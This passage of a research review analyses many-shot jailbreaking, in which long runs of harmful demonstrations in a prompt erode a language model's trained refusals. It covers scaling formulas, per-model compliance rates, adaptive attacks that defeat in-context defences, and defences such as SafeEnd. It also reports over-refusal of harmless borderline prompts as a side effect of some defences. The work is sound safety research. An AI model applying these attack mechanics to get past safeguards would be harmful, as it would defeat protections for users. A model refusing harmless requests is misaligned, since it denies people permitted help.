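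The researchers then trained directly against the attack. The new training data paired prompts containing up to 10 demonstrations, some harmful and some not, with harmless final answers. On tests with up to 30 demonstrations, the intercept rose again and the slope stayed about the same. Reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts had the same effect on a smaller Claude model. A higher intercept may protect a model with a short context window well enough, but the researchers warn that combining the demonstrations with another jailbreak can lower the intercept again.

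Fine-tuning did flatten the slope in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), which shares an author, Panickssery, with the original study. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and many-shot prompts that ended in a proper response. On one dataset, with 48 harmful demonstrations in the prompt, judges rated 56% of the model's answers as appropriate before the training and 98% after it. With 48 demonstrations of insults, the figure rose from 4% to 100%. On three of the four datasets, further demonstrations no longer made the bad answer more likely. The model could still learn a harmless task from examples, but judges preferred the original model's replies in ordinary conversation.

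Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to training examples that disguised which speaker was which, but the length of their training prompts may matter more. They trained on prompts with up to 49 harmful demonstrations, or 65 with insults, and tested on no more than 48. Anil and colleagues trained on no more than 10 and tested on up to 30, so only their study tested whether the protection extends to prompts longer than those in training.

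On the dataset where the slope stayed negative, Ackerman and Panickssery project that jailbreaks would return at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this out of reach because it exceeds the 8,192-token limit they give for the model. But Kim and colleagues ran models of the same family at up to 128,000 tokens.

### A Bayesian version of the curve

A power law describes the curve without saying what the model has learned. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, a paper they revised in September 2025, derive a different formula from Bayes' rule. Their practical version reduces the possible tasks to two hypotheses, the one the demonstrations come from (+) and everything else (−):

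p(next example | n demonstrations) = [ρ₊P₊^(κn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(κn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(κn) + ρ₋P₋^(κn)]

The priors are ρ₊ and ρ₋. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of a matching example under the first and second hypotheses. The efficiency κ (the paper's K, which is unrelated to the floor in the power law) sets how much each demonstration counts, since a long, informative example may provide more evidence than a short one. The whole expression is an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by the posterior of each hypothesis. The derivation assumes that all demonstrations are equally informative and that their order doesn't matter.

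The formula separates two things that safety training might do. It could lower ρ₊, so that the model starts out doubting that compliance is wanted. Or it could lower P₊, so that the model is bad at producing harmful answers even when it is sure that the prompt calls for them. In this hypothetical case, P₋ is 0.01 and κ is 0.05:

| Demonstrations | ρ₊ = 1%, P₊ = 0.9 | ρ₊ = 0.01%, P₊ = 0.9 | ρ₊ = 1%, P₊ = 0.05 |
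|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 43% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 40 | 89% | 41% | 1.8% |
| 60 | 90% | 89% | 3.2% |

Making the prior a hundred times smaller only delays the rise by about 20 demonstrations. With the lower P₊, compliance can never exceed 5%.

To see which of these happens, Arora and colleagues first trained small networks on artificial text from five sources, built like Xie and colleagues' data. They then fine-tuned the networks to favour one source and tried to bring the others back with demonstrations. Light supervised fine-tuning strongly changed the priors but left the networks' knowledge of each source mostly intact. Heavier fine-tuning reduced that knowledge too, and larger networks needed more training before the priors shifted.

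DPO affected the networks' knowledge more. It lowered P₊ for both the unwanted sources and the favoured one. This is a known problem with DPO, because its objective rewards the gap between the better and the worse response, which the network can widen even while making both less likely. All the formulas fitted worse as DPO training went on, so the fitted values became less reliable.

Arora and colleagues then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on two reasoning benchmarks, three sets of personality questions and a new set of harmful requests. The tuned model had lower priors for the unsafe behaviours, but with enough demonstrations the posterior for them rose close to its maximum in both versions. They conclude that instruction tuning mostly changed the prior, and suggest that tuning may use too little computation, compared with pre-training, to change much else.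 This agrees with the unchanged slopes that Anil and colleagues found in Claude.

The conclusion assumes that the fitted numbers represent real priors and knowledge. On the artificial data, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5% better than the other three formulas did. But on seven instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, it fitted about as well as two versions of the power law and slightly worse than a logistic curve. Arora and colleagues accept that curves with no Bayesian basis fit equally well, and they don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

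Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, offer a rival explanation based on gradient descent, in which the demonstrations act like temporary fine-tuning on harmful data. They recorded the activations of two small models for the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the activations moved gradually from the region typical of harmful requests to the one typical of harmless requests. But their equation for this shift averages over the demonstrations, so with a fixed step size, 16 similar demonstrations would move the model no further than one. The equation therefore doesn't explain the growth they observed. The drift would also fit a Bayesian account, in which the activations carry the model's changing belief about what the prompt calls for.

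### Can a prompt always bring a behaviour back?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight w, and a well-behaved one:

P(text) = w × P_bad(text) + (1 − w) × P_good(text)

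A prompt changes these weights. If it consists of sentences that are much more likely under the bad component, that component's share grows with every sentence, until the model behaves almost exactly like it. The number of sentences needed is at most

[log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / β

where ε is how close the model's average behaviour has to come to the bad component's, and β is how strongly each sentence favours the bad component, on average. Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/w) is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20 for some behaviours in Llama models. With ε = 0.1, the bound is then between about one and seven sentences, even though w is less than one in 60 million.

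Making the bad component rarer helps little, as in Arora and colleagues' formula. Halving w adds only 0.69/β to the length. If the model generates n answers and a perfect scorer picks the best one, the bound grows by log(n)/β. The theorem would not apply if training removed the bad component entirely, because w would be zero.

The change in weights is arithmetic, since any distribution over texts can be written as a mixture. The other assumptions are harder to meet. The bad component has to stay bad whatever the prompt. Each additional sentence must provide evidence for that component, by at least β on average, although an appendix allows this evidence to fade slowly. The user must be able to enter a prompt of the required length, and nothing outside the model, such as a filter, can block it. The behaviour also needs a fixed score from −1 to 1 for every sentence, which is easier to imagine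 for politeness than for the harm in a long technical answer.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat with behaviours such as agreeableness. Nobody can extract the bad component from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its output as the prompt. The chat model turned disagreeable after a few sentences, close to the three their fitted values implied. The test used statements about personality rather than refusals of harmful requests, and the fine-tuned copy may differ from any component in the original model.

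They also found that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the version without safety training. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so that each bad sentence in a prompt is stronger evidence. If so, this could cancel some of the benefit of a smaller w.

### How robust are current models?

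There appears to be no published many-shot curve for any 2026 flagship model. Chen and colleagues give the most recent compliance rates found for this attack, and the newest models they tested date from 2025. On a standard set of harmful requests, they report compliance rates of 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The larger commercial models complied much less often than the two small open ones, although earlier work found that larger models were more vulnerable. The models also differed in training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

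It is unclear how many demonstrations produced these rates. In the paper's main results, they come from prompts with 32 demonstrations, but in a later passage Llama reaches 63.5% with 64, and Qwen rises from 22.0% with 32 to 39.5% with 256. In the same passage, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reach only 10.7% and 12.1% with 256.

According to Kim and colleagues, Meta reported that Llama 3.1 resisted the attack better after targeted fine-tuning. Without before-and-after curves of the attack's effectiveness against the number of demonstrations, nobody outside the company can tell whether the fine-tuning changed the slope or only the intercept.

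Single-request tests don't settle the matter either, because on a power law they mainly reflect the intercept. The security vendor Cisco found that single-message attacks succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%), but over several turns the rates rose to 11.16% for Opus and 24.68% for GPT-5.4. These were not many-shot attacks, so the results don't show how either model would respond to hundreds of demonstrations.

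*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) varied a model's state before an attack while keeping the attack the same. Across seven models and three kinds of attack, changing the state could substantially raise or lower the success rate. Most evaluations report a single rate for a model with no earlier context, although people rarely use deployed models that way.

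## What does a model infer when harmless and harmful requests are mixed?

Most requests in real conversations are harmless, and developers want models to answer them. In a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Dai and Patel mixed harmless exchanges with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and measured how each kind affected the response to a later harmful request.

### Which examples count?

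Suppose a model's context shows the museum's help desk telling eight visitors how old their belongings are and, against its policy, telling four others what theirs are worth. A new visitor then asks for a valuation. If the model infers from the examples that the desk answers any question, all twelve count equally as evidence that it will answer this one. If the model already expected the desk to answer questions about age, only the four valuations count. Both kinds of example may also matter, but in different ways.

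Dai and Patel write N_b for the number of harmless demonstrations and N_h for the number of harmful ones. They then compare three hypotheses about what the probability of compliance depends on:

- total count: f(N_b + N_h)
- harmful count: f(N_h)
- joint count: f(N_b, N_h)

Under the joint-count hypothesis, harmless examples could make the model more willing to answer a harmful request (amplification) or less willing (dilution).

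The experiments used four open models trained as assistants: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B, OLMo-3.1-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns of the conversation, normally with the harmless ones first. Each demonstration was at most 2,000 characters. In the main experiments, the harmless requests were everyday ones from the UltraChat collection. The test set was the 1,404 harmful requests described earlier.

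The first experiment used six totals of demonstrations, from 4 to 128, and at each total varied the harmful share from none to all. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo, compliance differed significantly across the mixes at every total and generally rose with the harmful share. GPT-OSS rarely complied at any mix, but the differences were still significant at four of the six totals. These results rule out the hypothesis that only the total number of demonstrations matters, at least when the harmless examples are everyday chat.

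### Dilution and amplification

To choose between the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They fitted a logistic regression to about 42,000 answers from each model:

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

The coefficient β₂ measures the effect of the harmless examples. It should be zero if only harmful examples matter, negative under dilution and positive under amplification. The fourth column below converts it into the change in the odds of compliance when the number of harmless examples in a prompt rises from 0 to 32, assuming natural logarithms.

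| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Change in odds from 32 harmless examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | −46% | Dilution |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | −50% | Dilution |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | −4% | No detectable effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | +12% | Slight amplification |

If harmful demonstrations had raised Gemma's compliance to 50%, adding 32 harmless ones would lower it to about 33%. In GPT-OSS, adding 32 harmless demonstrations would raise a compliance rate of 10% to only about 11%. The evidence for that increase is also weak, because its p-value of 0.011 would barely pass a correction for testing four models (a threshold of 0.0125), and the paper doesn't apply one here.

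The absolute rates are less certain than the direction of these effects. Dai and Patel counted refusals with WildGuard, a classifier. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) measured WildGuard's agreement with human labels at 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and its own judge's at 0.81. Those labels were for answers to borderline prompts, so WildGuard may do better on plainly harmful ones. Its mistakes could produce dilution by themselves only if they varied with the number of harmless examples.

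### Why might harmless examples strengthen a refusal?

Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary exchanges cue Llama and Gemma to act in their role as a "helpful and harmless assistant", which includes refusing harmful requests. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some indirect support. It measured how close a model's activations were to those of its usual assistant persona during one turn, then made a harmful request in the next. When the activations were close, Qwen 3 32B very rarely gave a harmful answer. However, the study asked the model to play different roles in the first turn, so the result may not apply to a list of ordinary questions and answers.

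Dilution could also happen without any persona, because in Bigelow and colleagues' formula each example counts for less as the total grows. The hypothetical model from earlier has a starting point of −6 and evidence that grows with the square root of the number of examples, so 32 harmful demonstrations bring it to 42% compliance. Adding 96 harmless demonstrations, which carry no evidence either way but count towards the total, halves the harmful ones' evidence from 5.7 to 2.8, and compliance falls to 4%. The gradient-descent account predicts similar dilution, because the harmless examples contribute no error but increase the number of examples over which the step is averaged.

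Under either of these explanations, harmless demonstrations can only cancel the effect of harmful ones, so compliance should never fall below its level with no demonstrations. But with 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with none. It complied 7 points more often than that baseline with 32 of each, and 17 points more often with 48 harmful and 16 harmless. Something in the mostly harmless context must have pushed Llama towards refusing. Gemma stayed well above its baseline in all three mixes, which fits either explanation.

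The extra effect in Llama might come from the length of the prompt, since every added example makes it longer. In *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025), 200,000 tokens of random padding raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful agent tasks from about 5% to about 40%, but at least halved Grok 4 Fast's rate, which was initially about 80%. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that models declined harmless questions with a false premise more often as the context grew. Claude Haiku's refusal rate on these questions rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models also refused unsafe requests more often as long dialogues went on.

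Dai and Patel did not pad any prompt with neutral text as long as the harmless examples, so their coefficients combine the effect of those examples with the effect of a longer prompt. Kim and colleagues reported results in the opposite direction for Llama models, but their harmless examples came after an instruction that encouraged compliance.

There appears to be no published replication of Dai and Patel's experiment that could settle the disagreement.

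### When the effect appears in training

OLMo's developers release versions of the model from successive stages of training, so Dai and Patel could repeat the second experiment on each one.

| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | β₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | Amplification |
| After DPO | −0.011 | No detectable effect |
| After reinforcement learning | −0.012 | No detectable effect |

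After supervised fine-tuning, 32 harmless examples in context raise OLMo's odds of complying with a harmful request by about 38%. At this stage, examples of an assistant helping with ordinary requests seem to make the model more cooperative in general. The effect disappears after DPO and does not return after the final round of reinforcement learning, which lowers compliance overall.

Dai and Patel call preference optimisation "the critical training stage" in their abstract, but in the body they say more cautiously that it coincides with the change. The comparison covers one family of models, and each stage used different data as well as a different method. An extra round of supervised fine-tuning on the DPO requests might have had the same result. It's also unclear why DPO would leave OLMo unaffected by harmless examples when the same kind of examples make Llama and Gemma refuse more. Dai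 and Patel had no intermediate versions of those two models to compare.

### Order and format

The position of the demonstrations mattered in every model except GPT-OSS. With 32 of each kind, changing only their order moved compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Examples close to the final request had the most influence, which agrees with the decay that Gupta and colleagues found with coin flips. This also makes the dilution more notable, because the harmless examples in the dilution experiments came first, where they should have had the least effect.

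Dai and Patel also tested whether a model can copy the style of the examples without copying their compliance. They began every demonstrated response with the same phrase, either a neutral one or one that signalled agreement, and counted how often the model's own response began that way. When Llama refused, it still used the neutral opening 87% of the time. Gemma almost never used either opening when it refused, but it began 52% of its compliant responses with the agreeable one.

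Llama can therefore copy a format from the context without copying the behaviour that came with it. In the mix that took its compliance 10.5 points below the baseline, it used the neutral opening in about nine out of ten responses. This weakens the idea that refusing is just another element of style. Format and compliance are not completely independent, though, since an agreeable opening in the examples changed how often three of the models complied, and in Gemma it reduced compliance. Gemma's refusals seem to replace the whole response, including the parts it would otherwise have copied.

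### Do near misses work differently from ordinary chat?

Everyday requests are easy to tell from harmful ones, so in an appendix Dai and Patel replaced them with two pools of near misses, which resemble harmful requests more closely. One pool came from OR-Bench, a set of borderline prompts, and the other was the set of harmless rewrites mentioned earlier, one for each of the 1,492 harmful requests in the demonstration pool. At the museum, "What would my clock fetch at auction?" might become "What would my clock need to keep time?" The demonstrated responses comply with the requests in both pools.

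They report the same trends for all three pools. From this they conclude that models respond to whether the assistant complied with a genuinely harmful request, and that topic and surface similarity do not matter.

The experiment cannot establish that much, because it only repeated the first test, which varied the harmful share of a fixed total number of examples. Each extra harmful example replaces a harmless one, so compliance can rise with the harmful share whether the harmless examples dilute the effect of the harmful ones, amplify it or do nothing. The table shows this for a hypothetical model that follows the regression formula, with 32 examples in total, β₀ = −2 and β₁ = 0.8.

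| Effect of harmless examples | None harmful | 25% harmful | 50% harmful | 75% harmful | All harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution (β₂ = −0.2) | 6% | 29% | 43% | 53% | 69% |
| No effect (β₂ = 0) | 12% | 44% | 57% | 64% | 69% |
| Amplification (β₂ = +0.1) | 16% | 52% | 63% | 69% | 69% |

Ordinary chat could dilute the effect of harmful examples while near misses amplify it, and the trend would still look the same. Dai and Patel calculated β₂ only for ordinary chat, so we don't know whether near misses dilute the effect.

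Their own statistics also suggest that the three pools are not equivalent. For each pool and total, the paper gives the p-value of a chi-squared test, which asks whether compliance differs between the five mixes. The chi-squared statistic itself can be worked out from the p-value. Every test used the same number of answers, so a larger statistic means that replacing harmless examples with harmful ones made a bigger difference. These are the values for Llama, where anything above about 14 is significant:

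| Total examples | Ordinary chat | Harmless rewrites | Borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 117 | 77 | 22 |
| 8 | 294 | 215 | 74 |
| 16 | 719 | 888 | 283 |
| 32 | 838 | over 1,390 | 566 |
| 64 | 911 | over 1,390 | 881 |
| 128 | 748 | over 1,390 | 905 |

If only harm mattered, the columns should be about the same. With up to 32 examples, however, the difference between harmful and borderline requests affected Llama much less than the difference between harmful requests and everyday chat. One explanation is that Llama treats an answer to an alarming but harmless question as partial evidence that it should answer harmful ones too. The rewrites, which keep the sentence structure but usually lose the alarming subject, don't show this weaker effect with 16 or more examples. Llama may therefore be sensitive to subject or vocabulary but not to sentence structure. Gemma fits the paper's conclusion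 better, because its statistics for everyday chat and borderline prompts are nearly identical when the total number of examples is small.

For GPT-OSS with 128 examples, the statistic is about 162 for ordinary chat and 128 for borderline prompts, but only about 6 for the rewrites, which is not significant. Dai and Patel attribute the weak results to the model's general robustness, but that doesn't explain why two pools show a clear difference and the third shows none. The rewrites were the only pool that the researchers shortened to match the length of the harmful demonstrations, so GPT-OSS may have been reacting to conversation length in the other two.

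The pools also don't show which part of a demonstration matters. Harmful demonstrations contain both a harmful request and a harmful answer, while harmless ones contain neither, so the model could be responding to the request, the answer, or both.

Unlike Winston's examples, the prompts also didn't place near misses beside their counterparts. Each rewrite has a harmful original, but the examples in each prompt were drawn at random from the two pools. If the draws were independent, a prompt with 32 examples from each pool would contain fewer than one matching pair on average. Even in a matching pair, the assistant would answer both requests, so both would have the same label and a learner couldn't find a boundary between them.

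### Better-matched harmless examples

A related experiment in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controls more tightly for resemblance, though it doesn't measure refusal. It tests whether putting reckless advice about finance or extreme sports in a prompt makes Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to questions on unrelated subjects harmful too. For comparison, the researchers wrote safe advice on the same topics, in the same register and within two words of the same length.

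When the prompt presented the advice as a pattern to continue, 54.3% of Gemini's answers were harmful after reckless advice in either field, and none were harmful after safe advice matched for topic, style and length. Gemini was therefore responding to the content of the advice. This is better evidence for Dai and Patel's conclusion than their own comparison of pools, although it concerns a different behaviour.

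Liu and colleagues also found that harmful content had little effect unless the prompt presented it as behaviour to imitate. In one test of Gemini on financial advice, 37.5% of answers were harmful when the prompt included reckless replies as ordinary demonstrations, but none were when it labelled the same replies as negative examples. Gemini evidently responded to the label rather than simply copying the replies. The harmful demonstrations had no apparent effect on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5.

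A model might also recognise harm and comply anyway. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that models' activations represent a request's harmfulness partly separately from the tendency to refuse it. During multi-turn attacks, the activations continued to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more reliably than they indicated refusal. If the same is true of mixed demonstrations, harmful examples could raise compliance without changing which requests the model represents as harmful.

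### Contexts without a boundary

None of Dai and Patel's prompts contained a refusal, so the examples only showed requests being answered. A model that refused a harmful request at the end had to get the distinction between harmless and harmful requests from its training. The experiment shows how well a trained refusal persists after examples of different kinds of compliance, but not whether examples can teach a model which requests to refuse.

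The final request was also always harmful, so an increase in refusals could mean that Llama and Gemma had become better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, or that they had become more cautious about everything. In some dialogues in *Persistent Personas?*, refusals of harmless requests rose along with refusals of unsafe ones. Dai and Patel ask whether developers could use harmless demonstrations as a defence. To find out, someone would have to end the same conversations with borderline prompts. The defence would apparently do nothing for OLMo or GPT-OSS.

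*Refuse without Refusal* used a prompt that contained a general instruction to be helpful and safe, a few harmful requests that were declined, and a few harmless ones that were answered. The three models were base models, so they had no assistant training and no trained refusals that the examples could override. When the demonstrated refusals included both an apology and a reason, the models complied with at most 4% of harmful test requests. But they also refused between 35% and 52% of borderline prompts, including the one about how to kill a Python process.

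The harmless demonstrations in those prompts were ordinary requests, far from the boundary, so they did little to rule out a broad rule such as "decline anything that sounds dangerous". Demonstrations that answered near misses might have ruled it out, but the researchers didn't try them. Removing the explicit refusal and leaving only the reason helped considerably. Llama then answered more than 80% of the borderline prompts, while still complying with only 6% of the harmful ones.

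Showing a model both harmful and harmless examples also doesn't guarantee that it picks up the intended difference. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) changed models' weights instead of their prompts, training them on poisonous recipes for fish and safe recipes for everything else. The models behaved well in ordinary tests but badly when the conversation turned to fish or the sea. Preventing this in a prompt would require harmful and harmless examples that differ only in the harm, with a refusal after each harmful example and an answer after each harmless one.

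## What does a refusal shown in the context teach?

Dai and Patel's prompts showed only requests that the assistant answered. A prompt can also include requests that the assistant declined, and what a model should learn from those refusals depends on whether the prompt presents each one as the right response or as a mistake.

### One notice, two lessons

Suppose the newsletter editor takes on a helper, who thinks two house styles are equally likely. In the lively style most notices have an exclamation mark, and in the plain style none should. She shows him "Seed swap! Sat 4 May, 10:00. Church hall." To update his belief, he needs the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that she would show him this notice under the lively style divided by the same probability under the plain style. The figures here are hypothetical:

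| How she presents the notice | Probability if lively | Probability if plain | Ratio | Belief in lively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a model to follow | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 | 97% |
| As a mistake | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1/8 | 11% |
| With an unclear mark | 0.325 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 61% |

The notice is the same in every row. The probability of 0.40 is well below 1 because an editor with a plain style could have picked some other mistake, such as a missing date. In the last row, the helper can't tell whether the word "wrong" belongs to this notice or the next one, so he averages the first two rows. His belief in the lively style then goes up, although the editor meant the notice as a warning. With these figures, he has to be at least 62% sure that "wrong" applies to this notice before it counts against exclamation marks.

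A refusal works the same way. If the museum's help desk declines to value a clock and the prompt presents the refusal as correct, the example supports the rule "decline valuations". If the prompt marks the refusal as a mistake, the example supports "answer valuation requests", provided the model takes the mark into account.

### Refusals shown as wanted

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and Wang (2023) tried to protect models with a method they call in-context defence. They put a few harmful requests to a model directly, kept its refusals, and placed one or two of these exchanges before every later request. The later requests included extra text designed to get past refusals. The researchers either prepared this text in advance or used an adaptive attack, in which an algorithm searches for text that works even with the example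 refusals in the context. The table gives compliance rates for three small models from 2023. For the prepared attacks, it gives the rate for the more effective of two texts.

| Model | Attack | No refusals | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Prepared | 90% | 17% | 6% |
| Vicuna | Adaptive, by trial and error | 91% | 86% | 81% |
| Vicuna | Adaptive, using the weights | 95% | 81% | 65% |
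| Llama 2 | Prepared | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Adaptive, by trial and error | 12% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 2 | Adaptive, using the weights | 38% | 26% | 20% |
| Falcon | Prepared | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Falcon | Adaptive, by trial and error | 81% | 14% | 3% |
| Falcon | Adaptive, using the weights | 92% | 13% | 1% |

Two refusals shown in the context nearly stopped the prepared attacks, but they gave Vicuna little protection against adaptive ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that the trial-and-error attack did well against Vicuna because the attack's text was four times as long as the refusals.

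They also claim that the defence doesn't make models reject harmless requests. Their evidence is the average score on GLUE, a set of ordinary language tasks, which fell from 62.0 to 60.2 with two refusals in the context, mostly because of Falcon. But GLUE doesn't test the borderline prompts where over-refusal shows up. The base models in *Refuse without Refusal* refused many such prompts after seeing a few refusals.

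To explain why so few refusals are enough, Wei and colleagues use the same kind of mixture as Wolf and colleagues, with weight λ on a harmful component and 1 − λ on a safe one. In their formula, the number of harmful demonstrations needed again grows with log(1/λ), but the number of refusals needed grows with log(1/(1 − λ)), which is close to zero for a model that rarely misbehaves. If λ is 0.001 and each demonstration favours the component it matches by a factor of e (about 2.7), bringing the model's average harmfulness within 0.1 of the harmful component's takes ten harmful demonstrations. Bringing it within 0.1 of the safe component's takes only three refusals, because that component already has almost all the weight.

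This calculation assumes an otherwise empty context. If the context already holds 32 harmful demonstrations of the same strength, the odds on the harmful component have risen from about 1:1,000 to e²⁵:1. The formula then gives 29 as the number of refusals needed, nearly one for every harmful demonstration. It also doesn't account for where the refusals appear in the context.

### A few refusals against a long context

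Anil and colleagues tested in-context defence, which puts refusals at the start of the prompt, against 205 harmful demonstrations of deception. It reduced the compliance rate only from 61% to 54%. A written warning about jailbreaks, placed before and after the user's prompt, reduced the rate to 2%. Shorter prompts gave similar results.

The weak effect of the refusals fits the mixture calculation, since there were only a handful of them against 205 opposing examples. The warning's success is harder to interpret. The warning was an instruction rather than a set of examples, but it also appeared at the end of the prompt, where there were no refusals. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Anil and colleagues left it to later work to measure how much such a warning reduces a model's usefulness.

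The effect of demonstrations can depend on the instructions around them. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared system prompts that give the model a role, such as a safe assistant, with ones that set it the task of writing safe responses. They used four sets of test requests and six attacks. Adding a few demonstrations to role prompts raised the rate of safe answers by 2.0% on average, but adding them to task prompts lowered it by 6.6% on average and 21.2% at worst.

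They explain the fall by saying that demonstrations take attention away from the instruction. If 450 tokens of examples follow a 50-token instruction, the instruction's share of the attention might drop to roughly a tenth. But a role prompt of the same length would lose just as much, so this argument can't explain why only task prompts became less effective. The paper's mathematical analysis also assumes that the demonstrations are safe for role prompts but not for task prompts, so it doesn't compare the two under the same conditions.

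### One refusal after the request

Chen and colleagues got a much larger effect from a single refusal. Their defence, SafeEnd, follows the user's request with a short question about getting past security checks and a two-sentence refusal. This exchange is the same for every model and every request. The table compares SafeEnd with their run of in-context defence, which used ten refusals. Both were tested on many-shot prompts ending in requests from a standard harmful set.

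| Model | No defence | In-context defence | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

SafeEnd held the two small models to about these rates even with 256 harmful demonstrations in the prompt.

Showing the models a refusal in the context reduced their usefulness only slightly. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and no model lost more than 0.7 points on any of seven benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal only in the two small models. On XSTest, a set of borderline prompts, it rose from 9.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% in Qwen. On OKTest, a set of harmless requests, it rose from 8.0% to 8.4% in Llama and doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% in Qwen. By comparison, a defence that retrained Llama raised its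 over-refusal to 28.0% on XSTest and 17.0% on OKTest.

Chen and colleagues also tested two attacks that lead up to a harmful request over several turns. SafeEnd cut the success rate of both to 0.0% on all four models and two sets of requests, in one case from 100%, which looks almost too good. These attacks don't depend on a list of harmful demonstrations, so an explanation of SafeEnd has to cover more than many-shot prompts. The models still solve mathematics problems when SafeEnd is used, so they probably aren't treating the added exchange as the latest turn and responding to that instead of the user's request.

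The tests also didn't include an attacker who knows about the added refusal and works around it. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, such an attacker raised Vicuna's compliance from 6% to 81%.

### Is a harmful context like fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues designed SafeEnd to reverse the drift in activations they saw as they added harmful demonstrations. They measured this drift at the last token of the prompt, along two directions chosen to capture most of the variation among harmful and harmless requests shown on their own. After 16 demonstrations, test requests formed a separate cluster on the harmless side.

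Each activation vector has thousands of numbers, so two directions leave out most of what it contains. Chen and colleagues also don't report what happens after 16 harmless demonstrations. If those caused a similar drift, the drift would have more to do with the prompt's length or layout than with harmful content.

They give two arguments for their view that harmful demonstrations act like fine-tuning. The first, taken from earlier work on in-context learning, rewrites the effect of each token as a change in the weights W of the layer that follows attention:

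W′ = W + (W·ΔA)Aᵀ / ‖A‖²

A is the output of attention without the token, and ΔA is what the token adds to it. Multiplying W′ by A gives W(A + ΔA), which is exactly what the original weights W produce when the token is present. This is true of any token in any text, including harmless text. So the equation shows that a context can have the same effect as a change of weights, but not that this change resembles training on harmful answers.

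The second argument makes that connection by assumption. It defines the activations after N demonstrations as those the model would have after a small step of gradient descent on the harmful answers, and then approximates the resulting shift in the activations Z for a request x:

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z(x)·∇Lᵢ

Lᵢ is the model's error on the i-th harmful answer, and η sets the size of the step. This is a first-order approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line. It is only accurate for small steps, but the drift it is used to explain is large enough to move a request from one region to another. A direct test would fine-tune the same two models on the same demonstrations and check whether their activations moved in the same direction, but Chen and colleagues don't report one. They acknowledge that the approximation leaves out architectural details, how models choose output tokens, and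 differences in safety training.

The explanation has more trouble with the defence than with the attack. Chen and colleagues write the total shift at the request as a sum:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

In models of this kind, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a refusal that comes after the request can't change the request's activations. It can only affect later tokens, including the one from which the answer begins.

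If the effects of demonstrations add up, one refusal would need about 32 times the effect of each harmful demonstration to cancel 32 of them, and it should then work anywhere in the prompt, because order doesn't change a sum. Chen and colleagues argue that refusals do have a stronger effect, because safety training maps many different harmful requests to a small set of similar refusals. They don't measure how much stronger, and their own test of position suggests that this isn't the main reason SafeEnd works.

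### Does position explain the difference?

In that test, Chen and colleagues moved the same refusal to different places in Llama's prompt:

| Position of the refusal | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% |
| Middle of the harmful demonstrations | 42.5% |
| After the request | 4.2% |

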